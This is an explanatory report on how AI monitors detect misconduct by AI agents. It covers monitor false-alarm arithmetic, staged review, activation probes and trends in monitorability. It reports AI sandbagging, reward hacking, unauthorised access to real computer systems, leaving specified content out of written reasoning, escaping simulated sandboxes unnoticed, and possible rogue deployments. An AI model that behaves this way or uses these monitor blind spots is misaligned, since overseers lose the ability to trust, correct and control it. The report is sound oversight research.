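A year of progress in AI seems to have eliminated most missed cases of reward hacking but hardly any missed cases of sandbagging. A likely reason, which METR had raised as a possibility, is that some transcripts contain too little evidence of sandbagging for any monitor to detect it. If so, a weaker monitor is at less of a disadvantage in detecting sandbagging, because a stronger monitor would miss those cases too.

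Hall and Thompson also tried two more capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, as monitors, but both refused to classify the transcripts. A different prompt would probably have solved this, but they kept METR's wording so that the two studies were comparable.

Neither study provides much evidence about weak monitors of strong agents. All the sandbagging transcripts came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was less capable than GPT-5 and far less capable than GPT-6 Astra. The best results therefore come from monitors that were stronger than the agents they judged, and a monitor weaker than its agent would probably do worse. METR warns that the figures may be too high even for strong monitors, since its examples of sandbagging are often obvious and a capable model might learn to hide its intentions better.

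A harder test of sandbagging had worse results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team prepared models that deliberately underperformed, and another team could not reliably tell them from honest models that were doing their best. Training on even a single correct demonstration of the task consistently brought out the sandbagging models' full ability. But the honest models sometimes improved too, so treating improvement as a sign of sandbagging would raise false alarms. Developers who only want to know what a model can do could still train it this way without deciding whether it was sandbagging.

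### One flag in six

A monitor that catches nearly all reward hacking with a 5% false alarm rate will still raise mostly false alarms if misconduct is rare, as happens when detecting attacks on computer networks. Suppose a company checks 100,000 transcripts, 1% of which contain misconduct, and its monitor catches 98% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. It would correctly flag 980 transcripts and wrongly flag 4,950.

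| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad transcripts | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Good transcripts | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| All transcripts | 5,930 | 94,070 | 100,000 |

Only about one flag in six identifies real misconduct. At ten minutes per flag, checking them all would take one person almost 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. If misconduct were ten times rarer, there would be nearly as many flags, but only about one in 52 would be correct.

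The company may still be able to use this monitor to estimate how common misconduct is. People could check a random sample of 500 flags, which would take about two weeks instead of six months. They would find around 83 genuine cases, which suggests that there are about 980 among all the flags, give or take 190. After a small correction for missed cases, the company could conclude that about 1% of its transcripts contain misconduct, with a margin of error of 0.2 percentage points.

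People sort the genuine flags from the false ones, so this estimate doesn't depend on knowing the false alarm rate. It does depend on the miss rate, but a modest error there changes the result only slightly. If the monitor misses 10% of bad transcripts and the company believes it misses 2%, the estimate is about 0.92% instead of 1%.

The same error matters much more if the company needs to catch every case, because 100 bad transcripts get through instead of 20. Even if only 20 got through, people would have to find them among the 94,070 transcripts that the monitor passed, or about one in 4,700. The company could set the monitor to flag more, but would then have more false alarms to check. Hall and Thompson conclude that the AI monitors they tested are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but don't look feasible when catching nearly every case is very important.

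A second check can reduce the false alarms that reach people. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, researchers wrote detailed criteria for each kind of misconduct with help from Claude Fable, then revised them after trying them on 100 random runs. They then had GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from a different company, sceptically re-examine every case flagged as severe.

### From probes to people

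OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with several such stages, which the company uses to monitor its internal use of AI. Activation probes come first, followed by an AI reviewer, an AI agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. People handle the response. As in the escalation schemes described earlier, this order is meant to reserve the most resource-intensive review for the cases that need it most.

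An activation probe, like the probes that estimated judges' confidence, is only a simple formula, so it can't follow an argument or check a program. It can still catch misbehaviour if the agent's internal activity is different when the agent misbehaves, because the probe then only has to detect that difference. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it with little enough compute to run in real time on a large scale. A probe is an extreme case of a narrow specialist, and much of its power comes from how the agent represents its own behaviour.

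Suppose the company in the earlier example sends its 5,930 flags to a stronger reviewer that recognises 95% of the genuine ones, wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones and makes its mistakes independently of the first monitor. The reviewer passes on 931 genuine cases and about 248 false ones. People then have about 1,180 cases to check instead of 5,930, and nearly four in five are genuine. But the number of misses rises from 20 to 69, because the reviewer wrongly dismisses 49 genuine cases and never sees the 20 that the first monitor missed. A cheap first monitor should therefore flag doubtful cases too, since later stages can remove its false alarms.

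Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a staged search on a much larger scale. During tests of their hacking skills, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts, and found three incidents. While gathering material for METR, it noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident.

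Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first filter for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

A simple search can do most of the detection here because internet access leaves recognisable traces. It would be much less useful for finding sabotage, which leaves no such standard traces. The search found all four known incidents again, but this is weak evidence that it missed nothing, since a search that catches only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time.

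OpenAI tests its own monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has testers try to defeat the monitors. The audits are particularly useful for estimating how much misconduct the monitors miss, because they can turn up cases that no monitor flagged, while recorded incidents include only misconduct that somebody has already found.

### What happens as agents improve

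AISI warned in May 2026 that monitoring might become harder as AI develops. In December, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of the properties that make agents monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

One of these properties is the need to write reasoning down. AISI gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing out any working, and measured each problem's difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take the student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese-language news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

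This weakens but doesn't refute METR's reason for expecting that monitoring an agent's reasoning would work. METR says agents were already completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, which is far more work than 40 minutes of mathematics. An agent probably still has to write a lot down to carry out a long and complicated plan. But a harmful decision within a long project may take much less thought than the project itself, so a monitor could read all the agent's written reasoning without finding that decision.

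AISI also tested whether models could leave specified content out of their reasoning when explicitly told to. Recent models were better at this than earlier ones, although they still had difficulty when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI had no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

In another test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach and do. A monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the sandbox with the weakest protection, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

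The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so the model got out unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so users of the released model would see this behaviour less often. A newer model, which AISI calls DERWENT without naming its developer, succeeded unnoticed in 32% of its attempts, lower than Mythos 5.2's figure but still more than twice the earlier level.

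The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions, perhaps because a long series of actions gives a monitor more chances to detect misbehaviour. Monitors that see only actions may therefore keep working best against elaborate plans and miss simple ones.

If written reasoning becomes less informative, weaker monitors will probably be affected most. A strong monitor has some chance of inferring an agent's goals from its actions, but a weak one may depend on the agent's own account of them. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

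### Monitors and the limits of today's agents

A company can have few serious incidents because its monitors are good, or because its agents aren't yet capable of serious harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies on both explanations. It argues that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, first because they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It then turns to safeguards, including monitoring. Anthropic says these would be likely to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment it already knows about, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from a hidden misalignment that affects everything a model does.

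The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the overall risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

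The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR did not retest the monitors. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

METR had reached a similar view of other companies' models. Its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026) focused on the model's capabilities rather than its alignment, because METR thought current models' limited capabilities did more than their alignment to prevent catastrophic loss of control. It expected alignment to matter more as capabilities improve.

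From its study of the four companies' internal models, METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a priority. METR expected agents to become substantially better at hiding and sustaining rogue deployments within months.

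The record of today's monitors is weak evidence of how well they would do against more capable agents. Less capable agents are easier to monitor because they are worse at hiding their misconduct. As agents improve, a monitor could still catch the same share of clumsy misconduct but a smaller share of all misconduct, because less of it would be clumsy.
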